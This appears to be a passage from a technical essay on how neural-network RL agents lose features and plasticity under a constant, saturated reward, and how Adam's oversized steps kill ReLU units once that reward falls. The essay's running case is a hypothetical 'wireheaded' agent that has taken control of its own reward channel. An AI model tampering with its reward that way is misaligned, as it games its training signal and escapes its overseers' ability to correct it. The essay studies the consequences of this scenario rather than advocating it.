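The outcome also depends on how the theorem scales the heads. Lyle and Rowland consider a second version, in which the heads' weights have variance 1 and the learning rate is 1/M. In that version, the reward term averages out, and the features decay to zero whatever the reward is. The first version also erases the differences between states when the reward is constant, but it leaves large, identical features.

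The same problem arises with successor features, which estimate the discounted sum of features that an agent will encounter from a state onwards. According to *Learning Successor Features the Simple Way* (2024), a network can minimize a common training loss for them by giving every state the same feature vector, without learning anything useful. The paper proposes training the features through the agent's value estimates, but its argument that this works relies on rewards and targets that differ between states. Under a saturated reward, these are the same in every state, so identical features would again be a perfect solution, though training wouldn't necessarily find it.

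Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Feature Evolution of Temporal Difference Learning*, prove that a single update on bootstrapped targets can improve the features of a two-layer ReLU network. The guaranteed improvement is proportional to the squared size of the part of the target that varies with the state. A constant target has no such part, so the guarantee disappears. The result gives no reason to expect such a network to build new features while the target is constant, and it doesn't cover whether the network would lose the features it already has.

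### The differences disappear before the value is learned

A world with two states shows how quickly the collapse would happen. At each step the agent stays where it is with probability 0.75 and moves to the other state with probability 0.25, so P has the rows (0.75, 0.25) and (0.25, 0.75). Averaging over next states with P leaves the constant pattern (1, 1) unchanged and halves the difference pattern (1, −1). These patterns are eigenvectors of P, with eigenvalues 1 and 0.5.

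Lyle shows that the error in each such pattern shrinks as exp(−t(1 − γλ)), where λ is the pattern's eigenvalue. With γ = 0.99, the rate is 1 − 0.99 × 0.5 = 0.505 for the difference and 1 − 0.99 × 1 = 0.01 for the constant pattern. The difference therefore shrinks about 50 times faster than the average estimate approaches 100.

The table shows two value estimates that start at 1 and −1, with a reward of 1 at every step. It uses Lyle and Rowland's simpler equation for an agent that stores a separate estimate for each state, because the infinitely many fixed heads never output 100. The differences between the states' features in the theorem shrink at the same rate as the difference between these two estimates.

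| Time t | Initial difference remaining | Average value estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0 |
| 1 | 60% | 1.0 |
| 5 | 8% | 4.9 |
| 10 | 0.6% | 9.5 |
| 100 | practically none | 63 |
| 460 | practically none | 99 |

By t = 10, the estimate has moved only about a tenth of the way to 100, but the states are already almost indistinguishable. If half the distance between the two states' feature vectors starts at 1, it falls below 0.01 at about t = 9. Lyle and colleagues used a threshold of 0.01 to measure the feature rank of Atari agents, so by that measure the rank would now be 1.

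In this model, the wireheaded agent in the opening case loses its features early, while its value estimate is still climbing. The long period afterwards, when its predictions are already correct, makes little difference.

How fast the difference shrinks depends on the environment, though. Suppose the agent stays in its current state with probability 0.999, as it might if the states were two buildings it rarely moved between. The second eigenvalue is then 0.998, and the difference shrinks at a rate of only about 0.012. At t = 10, 89% of it remains, and it doesn't fall to 0.4% until about t = 460, when the average estimate has reached 99. Distinctions between situations that rarely lead to one another would therefore last much longer than distinctions between neighbouring ones.

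The gap between the two rates also comes from bootstrapping. In Monte Carlo learning, an agent instead trains on the full sum of rewards it goes on to receive. Lyle and Rowland show that all parts of the error then shrink at the same rate, as e⁻ᵗ. The agent's estimate would be within 0.01% of the target by t = 10, and the differences would disappear at the same pace.

### A single head leaves most features alone

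Most of this depends on having many fixed heads. In an ordinary value network with one output, the error can move the features only along that head's weights. For example, if a network has two features and the fixed head (1, 0), training on a constant reward moves the first feature to the target value of 100 in every state. The second feature does not affect the prediction, so it receives no gradient and keeps its original values. If these were 0.3 in one state and −0.2 in another, a new final layer could still use them to separate the two states.

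A head that trains will turn as it does so, and might in time reach the other directions. But the two training equations limit how much damage it can do. Taken together, they imply that the matrix

ΦᵀΦ − (α/β) wwᵀ

never changes. (This is also a derivation from Lyle and Rowland's equations. It holds because the same errors drive both the features and the head.) The first term records how large the features are across all the states and how much they overlap. The second has a size in only one direction, that of w. The features can therefore shrink only along the direction in which the head initially pointed. A network that starts with 10 independent features keeps at least nine, however long the reward stays constant. It cannot reach the state in which all its inputs look alike.

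Lyle's simulations are consistent with this account. They used the training equations with zero reward on a four-room grid of 105 positions, with 10 features and either 1, 20 or 200 heads. With 20 or 200 heads, the features consistently came to resemble eigenvectors of the transition matrix. With a single head, they did not converge in any meaningful way. Fixed heads produced smooth patterns, in which neighbouring positions had similar features, as the theorem predicts. When the heads were trained too, the features ended up in the least smooth pattern, in which neighbouring positions differ sharply. The theorem assumes fixed heads, so it is a poor guide to an agent with trained heads, even an agent with many of them.

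In *Towards a Better Understanding of Representation Dynamics under TD-learning*, Tang and Munos (2023) analyse the opposite extreme, in which the features change slowly and the head always has the best possible weights for the current features. They prove that ΦᵀΦ then stays constant, so the features can rotate but cannot shrink or merge. With a constant reward, the head can predict 100 perfectly if some combination of the features is already the same in every state, as it is when the network has a bias (an adjustable constant added to its output). The error is then zero, so the features do not move.

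Real networks lie between these extremes, because their heads usually train at the same learning rate as the other layers. Tang and Munos found that speeding up the heads of DQN agents on Atari games usually hurt performance, because the heads absorbed much of the learning signal and left less for the layers below. In an agent with a saturated reward, the same effect would protect the features.

Some agents have many outputs with the same target. DQN has one output per action, and under a fully saturated reward every action is worth 100. QR-DQN estimates the distribution of returns, with a separate output for each of many quantiles. If the reward never varies, the return is certain, so all the outputs have to equal 100. By this theory, QR-DQN should be among the agents most at risk of collapse, and an agent with a single value output should be among those least at risk.

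Other prediction tasks would also help keep the features distinct. Lyle and Rowland add heads that predict the discounted sums of randomly generated rewards. In their model with many fixed heads, the features settle into a varied set of patterns even if the real reward is zero. Tang and Munos found that eight random rewards were enough to produce good features in small simulated environments with 30 states. An agent that wireheads but continues to predict its camera images, for example, has a constant target only for its value estimate.

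### Collapsed features can still recover in the model

Even where features collapse, the theorem doesn't show that they are hard to rebuild. Its equation for the features is linear and applies equally to old and new networks. The network in the two-state world has lost no plasticity, because if the reward started to vary again, new differences would grow at the same rate as the old ones disappeared (0.505) and reach half their final size by about t = 1.4.

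This is because the model lets each state's features change independently. In a real network, earlier layers use shared weights to compute the features of all states, and the gradient has to pass through those layers. Lyle and colleagues acknowledge that their setting differs from deep learning, which uses discrete steps and usually has no large ensemble of linear heads. They also suggest how collapse could become permanent. When training pushes ReLU features towards zero, random variation in the updates can push a unit's input below zero for every state, which leaves the unit dead.

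They describe this for zero reward, but it could also happen while an agent learns a constant value of 100. To raise its estimates in every state, a network increases the features with positive final weights and reduces those with negative ones. A ReLU feature cannot go below zero, so units with negative final weights might be pushed down until they no longer respond to any state. In the theorem with random heads, about half of the entries of ε are negative, so about half of the features would be pushed down this way. They might not die before the estimate reaches 100, because the error shrinks as the estimate rises and the network could reach 100 by other means, such as its output bias.

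### What continues after the error reaches zero

Once a network predicts 100 for every input, its error is zero, and so is every gradient that depends on the error. If nothing else changes the weights, they stay the same, and further training does no harm.

The same applies to a separate policy network. With REINFORCE, for example, the running average of rewards rises to 1, so no action does better than average. Many methods also add a bonus for varied behaviour, which remains when the reward is constant. This bonus would slowly make the agent's actions more random and could erase skills the agent later needed.

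Each gradient step uses a random batch of experience, so the gradient is noisy when prediction errors differ between batches. This noise stops once the network's prediction is correct for every stored experience, because every batch then gives a gradient of zero. It continues only if something keeps creating errors, such as a slightly unsteady reward signal or states that the agent has not seen before. A network that predicts 99.7 in an unfamiliar state will receive a small correction, and each such correction trains it to ignore whatever made that state look different.

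Weight decay does not depend on errors. In its decoupled form, it multiplies every weight by a number slightly below 1 at each training step, whatever the gradient is. If that number is 1 − 0.00001, a weight whose gradient stays at zero halves in about 69,000 steps, since ln 2 / 0.00001 ≈ 69,300. After a million steps, less than 0.005% of it is left.

A weight that contributes to the prediction is partly protected from weight decay. If decay shrinks it, the prediction drops below 100, and the gradient from the resulting error pushes the prediction back up. But a network can output a constant using only its output bias. If that bias supplies the whole 100 and is exempt from decay, as biases often are, the other weights are unnecessary and will all shrink.

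The shrinkage multiplies across layers. After ten halvings, or about 693,000 steps, each weight is about a thousandth of its original size. In a network with three layers of weights, ignoring hidden biases, any part of the output that depends on the state is a product of all three layers, so it has shrunk by a factor of about a billion. The gradient that reaches any one layer depends on the product of the other two, so for the same new error it would be about a million times weaker than before. An optimizer that rescales small gradients could make up for some of this.

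Weight decay is therefore the clearest way a longer stretch of constant reward could do more damage than a shorter one. This conclusion comes from arithmetic rather than an experiment, and it applies only if the agent keeps training with weight decay throughout, since an agent that stopped training would keep its weights.

### The same output can hide different networks

As the comparison of two all-zero networks showed earlier, identical predictions can conceal very different abilities to learn. Three networks that all output 100 in every state would respond differently to a new target:

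| What produces the 100 | Could new final weights separate the states? | Does a new error reach earlier layers? |
|---|---|---|
| The output bias, with zero final weights and varied, active features | Yes | Yes, after the first update |
| Non-zero final weights on active features that are the same in every state | No | Yes |
| The output bias, with every hidden unit dead | No | No |

Suppose the correct values become 60 in one state and 40 in another. If the first network has the features (1, 0) and (0, 1) in these states, it can learn the new values by changing only its last layer, with final weights of 10 and −10 and a bias of 50. The second network must change its earlier layers first, which it can do as long as the inputs to those layers still differ, though it may be slow. The third can only change its bias, so it will settle at 50, the average of the two values, and remain wrong by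 10 in each state however long it trains.

Any of the three can occur under a constant reward. A network with a single trained head and no weight decay should stay close to the first if its features were healthy when the reward became constant. Training many heads on the same target pushes the network towards the second. The third requires units to die, either on the way to 100 or earlier in the agent's training. Units that were already dead when the reward saturated will stay dead while it remains constant.

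## Has training on constant or nearly constant targets been shown to harm later learning?

This has been shown only in part. Agents that go for a long time without reward can lose the features they would need to learn from it, and networks trained on targets far above zero become worse at learning new ones. A saturated reward would combine these two conditions, because its targets are all the same and far above zero. However, there is also some evidence against harm, because the number of dormant neurons in a network falls when its targets are held fixed.

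### Agents that see almost no reward

A reward of zero at every step is also a constant reward. If every reward in the opening case were lower by 1, the agent would receive zero forever, and the correct value of every state would be 0 instead of 100. An agent that never finds a reward therefore has to give every state the same value, as the wireheaded agent does, but it doesn't have to raise its predictions to a high level.

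Some Atari games give a nearly constant reward. In Montezuma's Revenge, a player has to make a long series of correct moves before scoring, so an agent that explores at random receives zero reward almost all the time. In Pong, one side or the other scores often. Lyle and colleagues (2022) compared the two games using three kinds of agent: double DQN (a variant of DQN that is less prone to overestimating values), QR-DQN, and a double DQN that also predicted randomly generated rewards. They ran each agent three times in each game and measured its feature rank as it trained.

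Feature rank was higher in Pong than in Montezuma's Revenge. It fell consistently only in games with rare rewards, and it collapsed most in QR-DQN. This agrees with the theory that features are most at risk when many outputs share the same target. Lyle and colleagues suspect that QR-DQN's units died as its features shrank. Predicting random rewards kept the feature rank higher, and the agent that predicted them also scored higher in Montezuma's Revenge.

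A fall in feature rank is not the same as a loss of plasticity. In a separate test on five games, Lyle and colleagues trained saved copies of DQN, QR-DQN and Rainbow agents to predict the outputs of random networks. In most games, including games with frequent rewards, copies saved later in training did modestly worse than earlier ones. Something besides a long run of zero reward can therefore also make these agents worse at fitting new targets.

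Lyle and colleagues also looked at the games in which Rainbow fails to reach human level. Agents with low feature rank scored less than half the human average, while those with high feature rank tended to score more. This is a correlation, and the causation could run in either direction, since an agent that finds more rewards also has more varied targets to learn from.

An agent can recover from feature collapse, as one run in Lyle's doctoral thesis shows. The run used a modified version of Pong that rewarded the agent for winning a point but did not penalize it for losing one. The agent happened to win no points during its initial random exploration, and its features collapsed. After several million frames its feature rank rose sharply, and it solved the game soon afterwards.

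It isn't clear what caused the recovery. The agent may have won a few points by chance, and the resulting errors would have let its network rebuild the features. If so, much of the delay was the time it took to win those points, and the rebuilding itself may have been quick.

The 2022 paper also includes an image task that begins with an exactly constant target. Lyle and colleagues trained networks to predict whether each of 1,000 handwritten digits was below a threshold. The threshold started at 0 and rose by 1 with each new task, so every label in the first task was 0. Small networks finished later tasks with larger errors, while the largest network benefited from its earlier training.

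This doesn't show that the all-zero task did harm, because the experiment didn't compare these networks with ones that skipped it. The later tasks also differ in difficulty. If each digit makes up a tenth of the images, a network that always predicts the average label has a squared error of 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 when the threshold is 1, and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 when it is 5. Errors could therefore rise for a while without any loss of plasticity.

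### Were the collapsed features part of the cause?

Agents that rarely find a reward might fail simply because they explore badly. Lyle and colleagues separated this from damage to the features with a method called Initial Feature Regularization, or InFeR. They attached k extra output heads to the last hidden layer and kept a copy of the network's initial weights, θ₀. During training, they added a penalty to the agent's usual loss, proportional to the average over stored states x of

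Σᵢ (gᵢ(x; θ) − β gᵢ(x; θ₀))².

Here gᵢ is the output of head i, θ are the current weights, and β is a scaling factor. With k = 10 and β = 100, each of the ten heads has to keep producing 100 times its initial output. Those outputs differ between states, so the network cannot give every state the same features without incurring a penalty, even if the reward is always zero.

InFeR improved Rainbow's average performance across 57 Atari games, with large gains in Montezuma's Revenge. Double DQN never received a reward in that game without InFeR, but with it the agent outperformed ordinary Rainbow over the last 40 million frames, even though it explored only by taking occasional random actions.

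InFeR gives the agent no information about the game and adds no exploration method, so these gains suggest that collapsed features were part of the reason the ordinary agents failed. Lyle allows for indirect effects of the improved features, and better exploration could have been one of them. An agent with varied features may consistently prefer some actions and so reach places that a nearly random player would not.

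Lyle and colleagues also gave Rainbow agents the output of a fixed random network as an extra feature available to the final layer. These agents did no better than ordinary ones, which suggests that the benefit came from the whole network and not just its last layer. InFeR slowed learning in a few games, such as Asteroids, apparently because it left the network less free to change. Doubling the width of the last hidden layer reduced or eliminated this disadvantage.

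These results are good evidence that a long period of identical targets can damage an agent's features, which can impair later learning. But the agents in Montezuma's Revenge had never found much reward. An agent capable of taking control of its reward channel would start the constant period with features it had already learned for other tasks, and those might degrade less.

### Targets with a large constant added

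Lyle, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks*, tested what happens when targets are far from zero. They trained convolutional networks to predict targets of the form

sin(10⁵ f(x)) + b,

where f is a randomly initialized network and b is the target offset, a constant added to all targets. The sine term is the same kind of near-random noise as in the earlier probe tasks. The offsets were 0, 8, 16 and 32. The paper's appendix describes the inputs as 10,000 colour photographs from a collection called CIFAR-10, though its main text mentions handwritten digits.

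The targets stayed fixed throughout this first stage, and there was no reward or bootstrapping. Lyle and colleagues then trained each network on a new set of random targets, with either the same offset or none. The larger the first offset had been, the larger the network's final error on the new targets, whether or not they had an offset. A network can therefore lose plasticity while training on fixed targets if their average is high enough.

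Large offsets also make the targets large, so Lyle and colleagues tested whether large targets alone caused the damage. They kept the average at zero and multiplied part of the target by different factors. This didn't affect how well the networks later learned targets without that part, so the damage came from the high average and not from large targets in general.

They then examined the networks' features for 128 images. In networks without layer normalization, the largest singular value of these features was around 10³ when the targets averaged zero and around 10⁸ when they averaged 100. In the opening case, where γ = 0.99, every state also has a value of 100.

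This largest singular value corresponded to one direction in feature space, along which all images had roughly the same value. The networks used that direction to produce the offset. An output bias could have produced it instead, but the biases stayed small and did not grow steadily with the offset.

A short calculation suggests that a network needing to raise all its predictions quickly will do so mostly through its features rather than its bias. Suppose the last hidden layer has 512 features, each with a value of about 1, and every prediction is too low by the same amount. One gradient step on the final layer raises the bias and each of the 512 weights by about the same amount, and each change adds about equally to the prediction. The bias therefore supplies only 1/513 of the increase, or about 0.2%.

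Another example shows how this slows later learning. Suppose that half the inputs have the features (c, 1) and the other half (c, −1), and that only the final layer is training, with half the mean squared error as its loss. The curvature of the loss is then c² along the first feature and 1 along the second. If c is 10, a learning rate above 0.02 makes the error along the first feature grow. At a safe rate of 0.01, the error along the second feature shrinks by 1% per step and takes about 460 steps to fall to 1% of its original size. If c is 100, the safe rate is 100 times smaller and the same reduction takes about 46,000 steps. The networks in the experiment used Adam, which adjusts the step size for each weight separately and could make up for some of this slowdown.

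The features degraded further when the offset disappeared. Most networks stopped using the direction that had carried it. But some networks trained with larger offsets removed it by killing units, which left their output coming entirely from the bias, so they could only predict the same number for every input.

The targets in these experiments resemble a saturated reward in their level, but the network still had to memorize a separate random number for each image. This difference may matter less than it seems, because the network begins by learning an almost constant target. At the start of training, when predictions are near zero, an offset of 32 contributes 32² = 1,024 to the mean squared error, and the random numbers contribute only about 0.5.

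Lyle and colleagues also report that the damage appears early. They measured how much a training step that raises a network's prediction for one image would change its predictions for others. After a few hundred training steps on targets with a high average, predictions for different images largely moved together. This helps the network learn a constant but makes it harder to learn a different value for each image.

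### An agent whose value estimates approach 100

Lyle and colleagues got the idea for the offset experiments from an agent that had lost plasticity on a very simple contextual bandit task, although the experiments themselves did not involve an agent. In the task, the agent sees a photograph from one of ten classes and chooses one of ten actions. It receives a reward of 1 if the action matches the class and 0 otherwise, and the next photograph is random regardless of the action.

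A DQN agent's estimates include future rewards, so even this task produces high values. With γ = 0.99, the correct action is worth 100 and every other action is worth 0 + 0.99 × 100 = 99. The network has to learn each photograph's class, plus a constant that rises towards roughly 1/(1 − γ) during training.

These numbers are very close to those of a wireheaded agent that still has to choose its wireheading action at each step. In the earlier example, that action was worth 100 and a single step of honest work was worth at most 99.2. The main difference is that a wireheaded agent could choose the same action in every state, so its network would not need to tell states apart, while the bandit agent has to keep distinguishing photographs.

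Lyle and colleagues measured plasticity by training saved copies of the agent for 2,000 steps to change their current predictions by random amounts. When the discount factor was high, the agent lost plasticity even with layer normalization. In a longer run of 500,000 steps, they tested layer normalization along with weight decay and categorical outputs, which turn value prediction into a choice among fixed values. Networks with none of these three methods soon did no better than random guessing on the probe task.

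The agent probably lost plasticity well before its estimates reached 100. DQN computes its targets from an older copy of the network, which the agent refreshed every 500 or 5,000 steps in these experiments. The main runs lasted 50,000 steps, so the copy was refreshed at most 100 times. Even if the network fitted its targets perfectly each time, 100 refreshes would raise the best action's estimated value only to about 63.

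A high discount factor also makes an agent depend more on its own estimates, which might itself do damage. Lyle and colleagues acknowledge that the bandit results alone can't distinguish this effect from that of the offset. The offset experiments are important support because they produced a similar loss without bootstrapping.

The bandit agent lost plasticity even though its targets climbed gradually, as they do towards 100 under a saturated reward. Networks usually cope better with gradual changes than with sudden ones. Lyle and colleagues demonstrated this by repeatedly giving random new labels to some of the photographs in a set. Replacing 1% of the labels at a time barely affected learning. Replacing 10% at a time, but less often, made performance decline much faster, even though the total number of replacements was the same. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing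 World?* (2026) also finds that plasticity loss is less of a problem when tasks change gradually. The bandit agent's targets may have climbed slowly enough to avoid the effects of sudden change, but this apparently didn't protect it from the effects of a high average.

### Dormant neurons decrease when targets stay fixed

The main evidence against harm comes from Sokar and colleagues, who found that an image classifier had fewer dormant neurons over time when its labels stayed fixed. The number of dormant neurons also fell when they trained value networks on recorded Atari play and gave each input a fixed random target instead of a bootstrapped one. A constant target never changes either, so these results might suggest that an agent with a saturated reward would be safe from plasticity loss, or would even recover some of its dormant neurons.

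But the fixed targets in these experiments still differed from one input to another, so a network could fit them only by computing features that tell the inputs apart, which takes many of its units. A network can fit a constant target without such features. The agents in Montezuma's Revenge are a better guide because their targets were nearly constant, and their feature rank fell.

A network can also lose plasticity without any dormant neurons. The features that carry a large offset are highly active, so counting dormant neurons would miss the problem. The offset experiments used fixed targets, as Sokar and colleagues did, and the networks still became worse at learning. Sokar and colleagues' finding about dormancy doesn't contradict this, because they did not test whether their networks trained on fixed labels could learn a new task as well as fresh ones.

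A saturated reward would probably spare an agent the damage from repeatedly overwriting old predictions, but expose it to damage from a high average reward and from having no differences in reward to learn from. Which effect is larger could depend on the agent's design.

### Early training that teaches little

Researchers have also studied whether neural networks have a "critical learning period", an early phase in which poor training does lasting damage. In their 2022 paper, Lyle and colleagues cite a study of such periods by Achille and colleagues as a reason to suspect that fitting a series of targets makes a network less adaptable.

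Even useful early training can harm later learning, as suggested by pretrained networks that generalize worse than fresh ones. Berariu, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *A study on the plasticity of neural networks*, start from the observation that this gap can appear even when both stages of training use data from the same distribution. *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023) calls this an important example of plasticity loss, but notes that such results had not directly demonstrated the loss over a long series of tasks.

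These findings make it more plausible that a long uninformative phase could do harm, but they apply only loosely to the opening case. They concern what a network learns first, whereas the wireheaded agent enters its uninformative phase after it has learned enough about the world to take control of its reward.

### The missing experiment

The table compares the main experiments with a fully saturated reward.

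| Setting | Average target | Do targets differ between inputs? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | Close to 0 | Hardly at all | Feature rank fell |
| Random targets with an offset | 0 to 32 | Yes, by up to 2 | New targets became harder to learn as the offset grew |
| Bandit agent, γ = 0.99 | Rises towards 99 | Yes, by up to 1 | New targets became harder to learn |
| Fixed image labels | Not comparable (ten classes) | Yes | Dormant neurons became fewer |
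| Saturated reward, γ = 0.99 | Rises to 100 | No | Unknown |

There seems to be no published experiment in which researchers trained a network for a long time on an exactly constant, non-zero target, or an agent on a saturated reward, and then changed that target or reward. One may exist in a less well-known paper, since it would take little compute to run.

Researchers could train an agent on an ordinary task and save a copy of it. They would then give the agent a reward of 1 at every step, whatever it did, and save more copies after 10,000, 100,000 and a million steps. Finally, they would train every copy and a fresh network on the same new task and compare how quickly they learned. The first copy would be essential because the agent might already have lost plasticity while learning the ordinary task. A second run with a constant reward of 0 would show how much of any further damage was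 due to the targets being high.

The timing of the damage would also help identify its cause. The results on offsets suggest that most of the damage would appear early, while the value estimate was still climbing. If the copies kept getting worse long after the estimate had settled at 100, the likely cause would be something that continues when the error is zero, such as weight decay.

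## What happens in the network when a long-constant reward suddenly falls?

When the reward falls, the network has errors to correct for the first time in a long while. Their size depends on how the agent computes its targets, but a common optimizer can turn even small errors into unusually large changes to the weights. In experiments with image labels, such changes have killed many ReLU units within a few updates. A network could therefore keep its plasticity through a long constant reward and lose it just after the reward falls.

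### The first errors

Suppose again that γ is 0.99 and the network predicts 100 in every state. Someone cuts the reward channel, and the reward drops from 1 to 0. The bootstrapped target is now 0 + 0.99 × 100 = 99, so the first error is 99 − 100 = −1. The error is small even though the agent has lost all its future reward, because the target still includes 99% of the network's old estimate for the next state. A threat that has not yet lowered the reward causes no error, and so no update.

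The error is much larger if cutting the channel also ends the episode, the stretch of experience over which the agent adds up its rewards. There is then no next state to estimate, so the target is 0 and the error is −100. A Monte Carlo agent would have an error of about the same size after recording a long enough run of zeros.

Bootstrapping turns a sudden loss of reward into a gradual change in the network's targets. Many agents, such as DQN, compute bootstrapped targets from a target network, an older copy of the network that is refreshed periodically. If the network fits its targets fully before each refresh, every round multiplies the estimate by 0.99, so the estimate halves after about 69 rounds and falls below 1 after 459. The first halving takes about 34,500 gradient steps with a refresh every 500 steps, and about 345,000 with a refresh every 5,000.

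A replay buffer slows the change further. Suppose the buffer holds 100,000 steps of experience, all with a reward of 1. After 1,000 steps without reward, the new steps make up only 1% of the buffer. If the old and new experiences come from the same states, the network can at best fit their average target of 99.99, which is only 0.01 below its current prediction of 100.

The first errors also contain no information about how to restore the reward. If the reward is 0 whatever the agent does, the target is 99 in every state, and the network can fit it by lowering all its predictions equally. The targets start to differ between states only after the agent does something that restores some reward.

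A separate policy network also starts to change. With REINFORCE, the running average of rewards is still close to 1, so a reward of 0 is far below average and the update makes the agent's last action less likely. This continues until the running average has fallen close to 0. These updates might help by pushing the agent to try something different.

### Adam's steps after a long quiet period

In plain gradient descent, a weight changes in proportion to its gradient, and with a squared error the gradient is proportional to the error. An error of −1 therefore moves the weights a hundredth as far as an error of −100. The Adam optimizer doesn't have this property. Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, designed it to set each weight's step from two running averages:

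mₜ = β₁mₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₁)gₜ and vₜ = β₂vₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₂)gₜ².

Here gₜ is the weight's gradient at step t, so m is an average of recent gradients and v an average of their squares. The optimizer then changes the weight by

−α · mₜ / (√vₜ + ε),

where α is the learning rate and ε is a small stabilizing constant that prevents division by zero. (Adam also corrects both averages for having started at zero, but late in training the correction has no practical effect.) The usual settings are β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999, so m mostly reflects the last ten or so gradients and v the last thousand. If the gradient is steady, m equals g and √v equals the size of g. Each step then has size α, however large or small the gradient is.

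While the error is zero, v shrinks by 0.1% at every step. After about 9,200 steps, √v has fallen to a hundredth of its former value. When a new gradient g arrives, m jumps to 0.1g, but √v rises only to √0.001 · g, or about 0.032g. The first update is therefore about 3.2 times the learning rate.

Kingma and Ba give this figure as the upper limit on Adam's steps, but the steps grow past it if the new gradient persists, because m catches up faster than v. Ellis, Jackson and colleagues (2024), in *Adam on Local Time*, derived a formula for the later steps. If a gradient has been steady for a long time and suddenly becomes k times as large, the size of the nth step afterwards, as a multiple of the learning rate, is

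[β₁ⁿ + k(1 − β₁ⁿ)] / √[β₂ⁿ + k²(1 − β₂ⁿ)].

The table gives values from this formula for the usual settings.

| Step after the change | Old gradients practically zero | Old gradients a tenth of the new |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| 12 | 6.6 | 5.0 |
| 100 | 3.2 | 3.1 |
| 1,000 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

If the earlier gradients were practically zero, the step size peaks at about 6.6 times the learning rate on the twelfth step after the reward falls. Over the first 100 steps, the weight moves about 4.7 times as far as it would in steady training.

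For this effect, the reward only has to stay constant long enough for v to decay to nearly zero, which takes on the order of 10,000 steps without errors. Another million steps would make almost no difference to how Adam responds when the reward falls.

An error of −1 produces the same first step as an error of −100, because both gradients are enormous compared with the earlier ones, which were near zero. The size of the error affects how many steps in a row go in the same direction. Suppose only the final layer is training, and the last hidden layer has 512 features, each with a value of 1. The predictions start at 100 and the learning rate is 0.001. The first step changes each weight by about 0.0032, which lowers every prediction by about 512 × 0.0032 = 1.6. If the new target is 99, this step overshoots it, and the next gradient points the other way. If the new target is 0, more than 30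 steps in a row push the predictions down. Bootstrapping therefore gives some protection, because it keeps each change of target small enough for the network to correct quickly.

These figures ignore ε. Kingma and Ba recommend 10⁻⁸, which is too small to matter unless the new gradients are also tiny. A large ε removes the effect. Lyle and colleagues (2023) used a version of Adam with a second constant, set to 0.001, inside the square root. For a new gradient of 0.01, the first step is then about 0.03 times the learning rate, and every later step stays below a third of the learning rate. They point out that DQN and similar algorithms often use a large ε, which suggests that researchers had already found safer values by trial and error.

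Some evidence suggests the problem matters in ordinary reinforcement learning. Ellis and colleagues found that gradients grow when an agent's training objective changes. They reset Adam's step counter, but not its two averages, each time DQN refreshed its target network. This makes Adam apply its early-training correction again, which limits the size of steps after a large jump in the gradient to about the learning rate. On a set of ten Atari games, agents trained this way reached 65.7% of human performance, compared with 28.8% with ordinary Adam.

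But the reset also changes the steps when the gradients do not jump, much as a learning-rate schedule would, so we can't conclude from the improvement that oversized steps were the problem. Clearing the averages as well reduced the score to 23.5%, which is hard to explain if outdated averages were the main cause of the harm. Lyle and colleagues similarly found that resetting only the optimizer did not improve plasticity in their small image-based tasks. But the agents in all these experiments were learning from rewards that still varied, so their gradients had probably not stayed close to zero for thousands of steps, whereas under a saturated reward they would.

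### How the large steps kill ReLU units

Lyle and colleagues demonstrated the danger most clearly, using a network that had fitted its targets perfectly. They trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units to memorize random labels for 5,000 handwritten digits, then replaced all the labels and continued training. With Adam's usual settings, training soon became unstable. Most of the ReLU units saturated, and the network did no better than a trivial predictor on a task that a fresh network could solve. When they set β₂ to 0.9 and added the larger constant, the network avoided this collapse.

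In their 2024 paper, Lyle and colleagues followed the units of a smaller network, with one hidden layer, through the same kind of change. They describe four steps:

1. **Confidence falls.** The network's old predictions are now confidently wrong, so the fastest way to reduce the error is to make all of them less confident. The outputs shrink over roughly the first hundred updates.
2. **The features shrink.** The outputs could shrink because the final weights get smaller or because the features do. In practice, the features mostly do.
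3. **Units receive less input.** A ReLU feature shrinks when the weighted sum going into the unit falls. In many units, the gradient lowers this sum for every image at once.
4. **The steps are too large.** Because v is out of date, the updates overshoot. Within a handful of steps, the sum is negative for every image, and the unit is dead.

In a control experiment, resetting Adam before training on the new labels roughly halved the number of units that died. The outdated averages therefore account for a large share of the deaths in this experiment, but the first three steps can kill units even without them.

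An example shows how much the step size matters. Take a unit with 100 active inputs, each equal to 1, whose weighted sum lies between 2 and 5 depending on the state. With a learning rate of 0.001, ten steady steps that lower every incoming weight reduce the sum by 1, and the unit stays active in every state. If the ten steps come just after a long quiet period and the gradient stays constant, they reduce the sum by about 5.5, and the unit is dead, meaning inactive in every state. Its gradient is now zero, but m decays gradually, so Adam keeps lowering the weights and reduces the sum by roughly as much again.

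Some of the damage in the label experiments was temporary. Once the network had erased its old predictions and begun to fit the new labels, some units became active again. A dead unit can recover if changes in earlier layers alter its inputs. Other units had the opposite problem, with weighted sums that were positive for every image. Such a unit still passes gradients, but it only outputs a weighted sum of its inputs, so a network with too many of them can compute little more than a linear function.

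No one appears to have traced these steps in an agent that has lost a saturated reward, but the first three have close equivalents there. The network has to lower its predictions in every state. If its features produce most of the value of 100, as they produced the offset in the experiments with large target offsets, the network can do this quickly by lowering the features with positive final weights. The error is also the same in every state, whereas with random labels it differed between images, so a unit's gradient is more likely to point the same way in every state.

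The fall in reward also endangers different units than the earlier climb did. Training pushed down units with negative final weights while the estimate rose towards 100, and it pushes down units with positive final weights as the estimate falls. In the worst case, the first group died during the climb and the second dies during the fall, leaving the network with only its output bias. This is an inference from the direction of the gradients, and a network that still has healthy units when the reward falls will not necessarily lose them all.

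### Sudden and gradual changes

If oversized steps cause much of the damage, smaller changes in the target should cause less damage. Two sets of experiments support this, though neither involves an agent.

The first is the experiment, described earlier, in which Lyle and colleagues repeatedly gave random new labels to a fraction of the photographs in a set, from 1% to 100% depending on the condition. Networks in the 1% condition went through 4,000 small changes, one every 1,000 steps, and those in the 100% condition went through 40 large ones. Networks lost more plasticity when a larger fraction of the labels changed at a time.

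Leaky ReLU units output a small negative number instead of zero when their input is negative, so they always pass some gradient. When 10% of the labels changed at a time, networks with these units declined slightly more smoothly than the others but followed the same trend. Sudden changes must therefore also do harm in ways that don't involve dead units.

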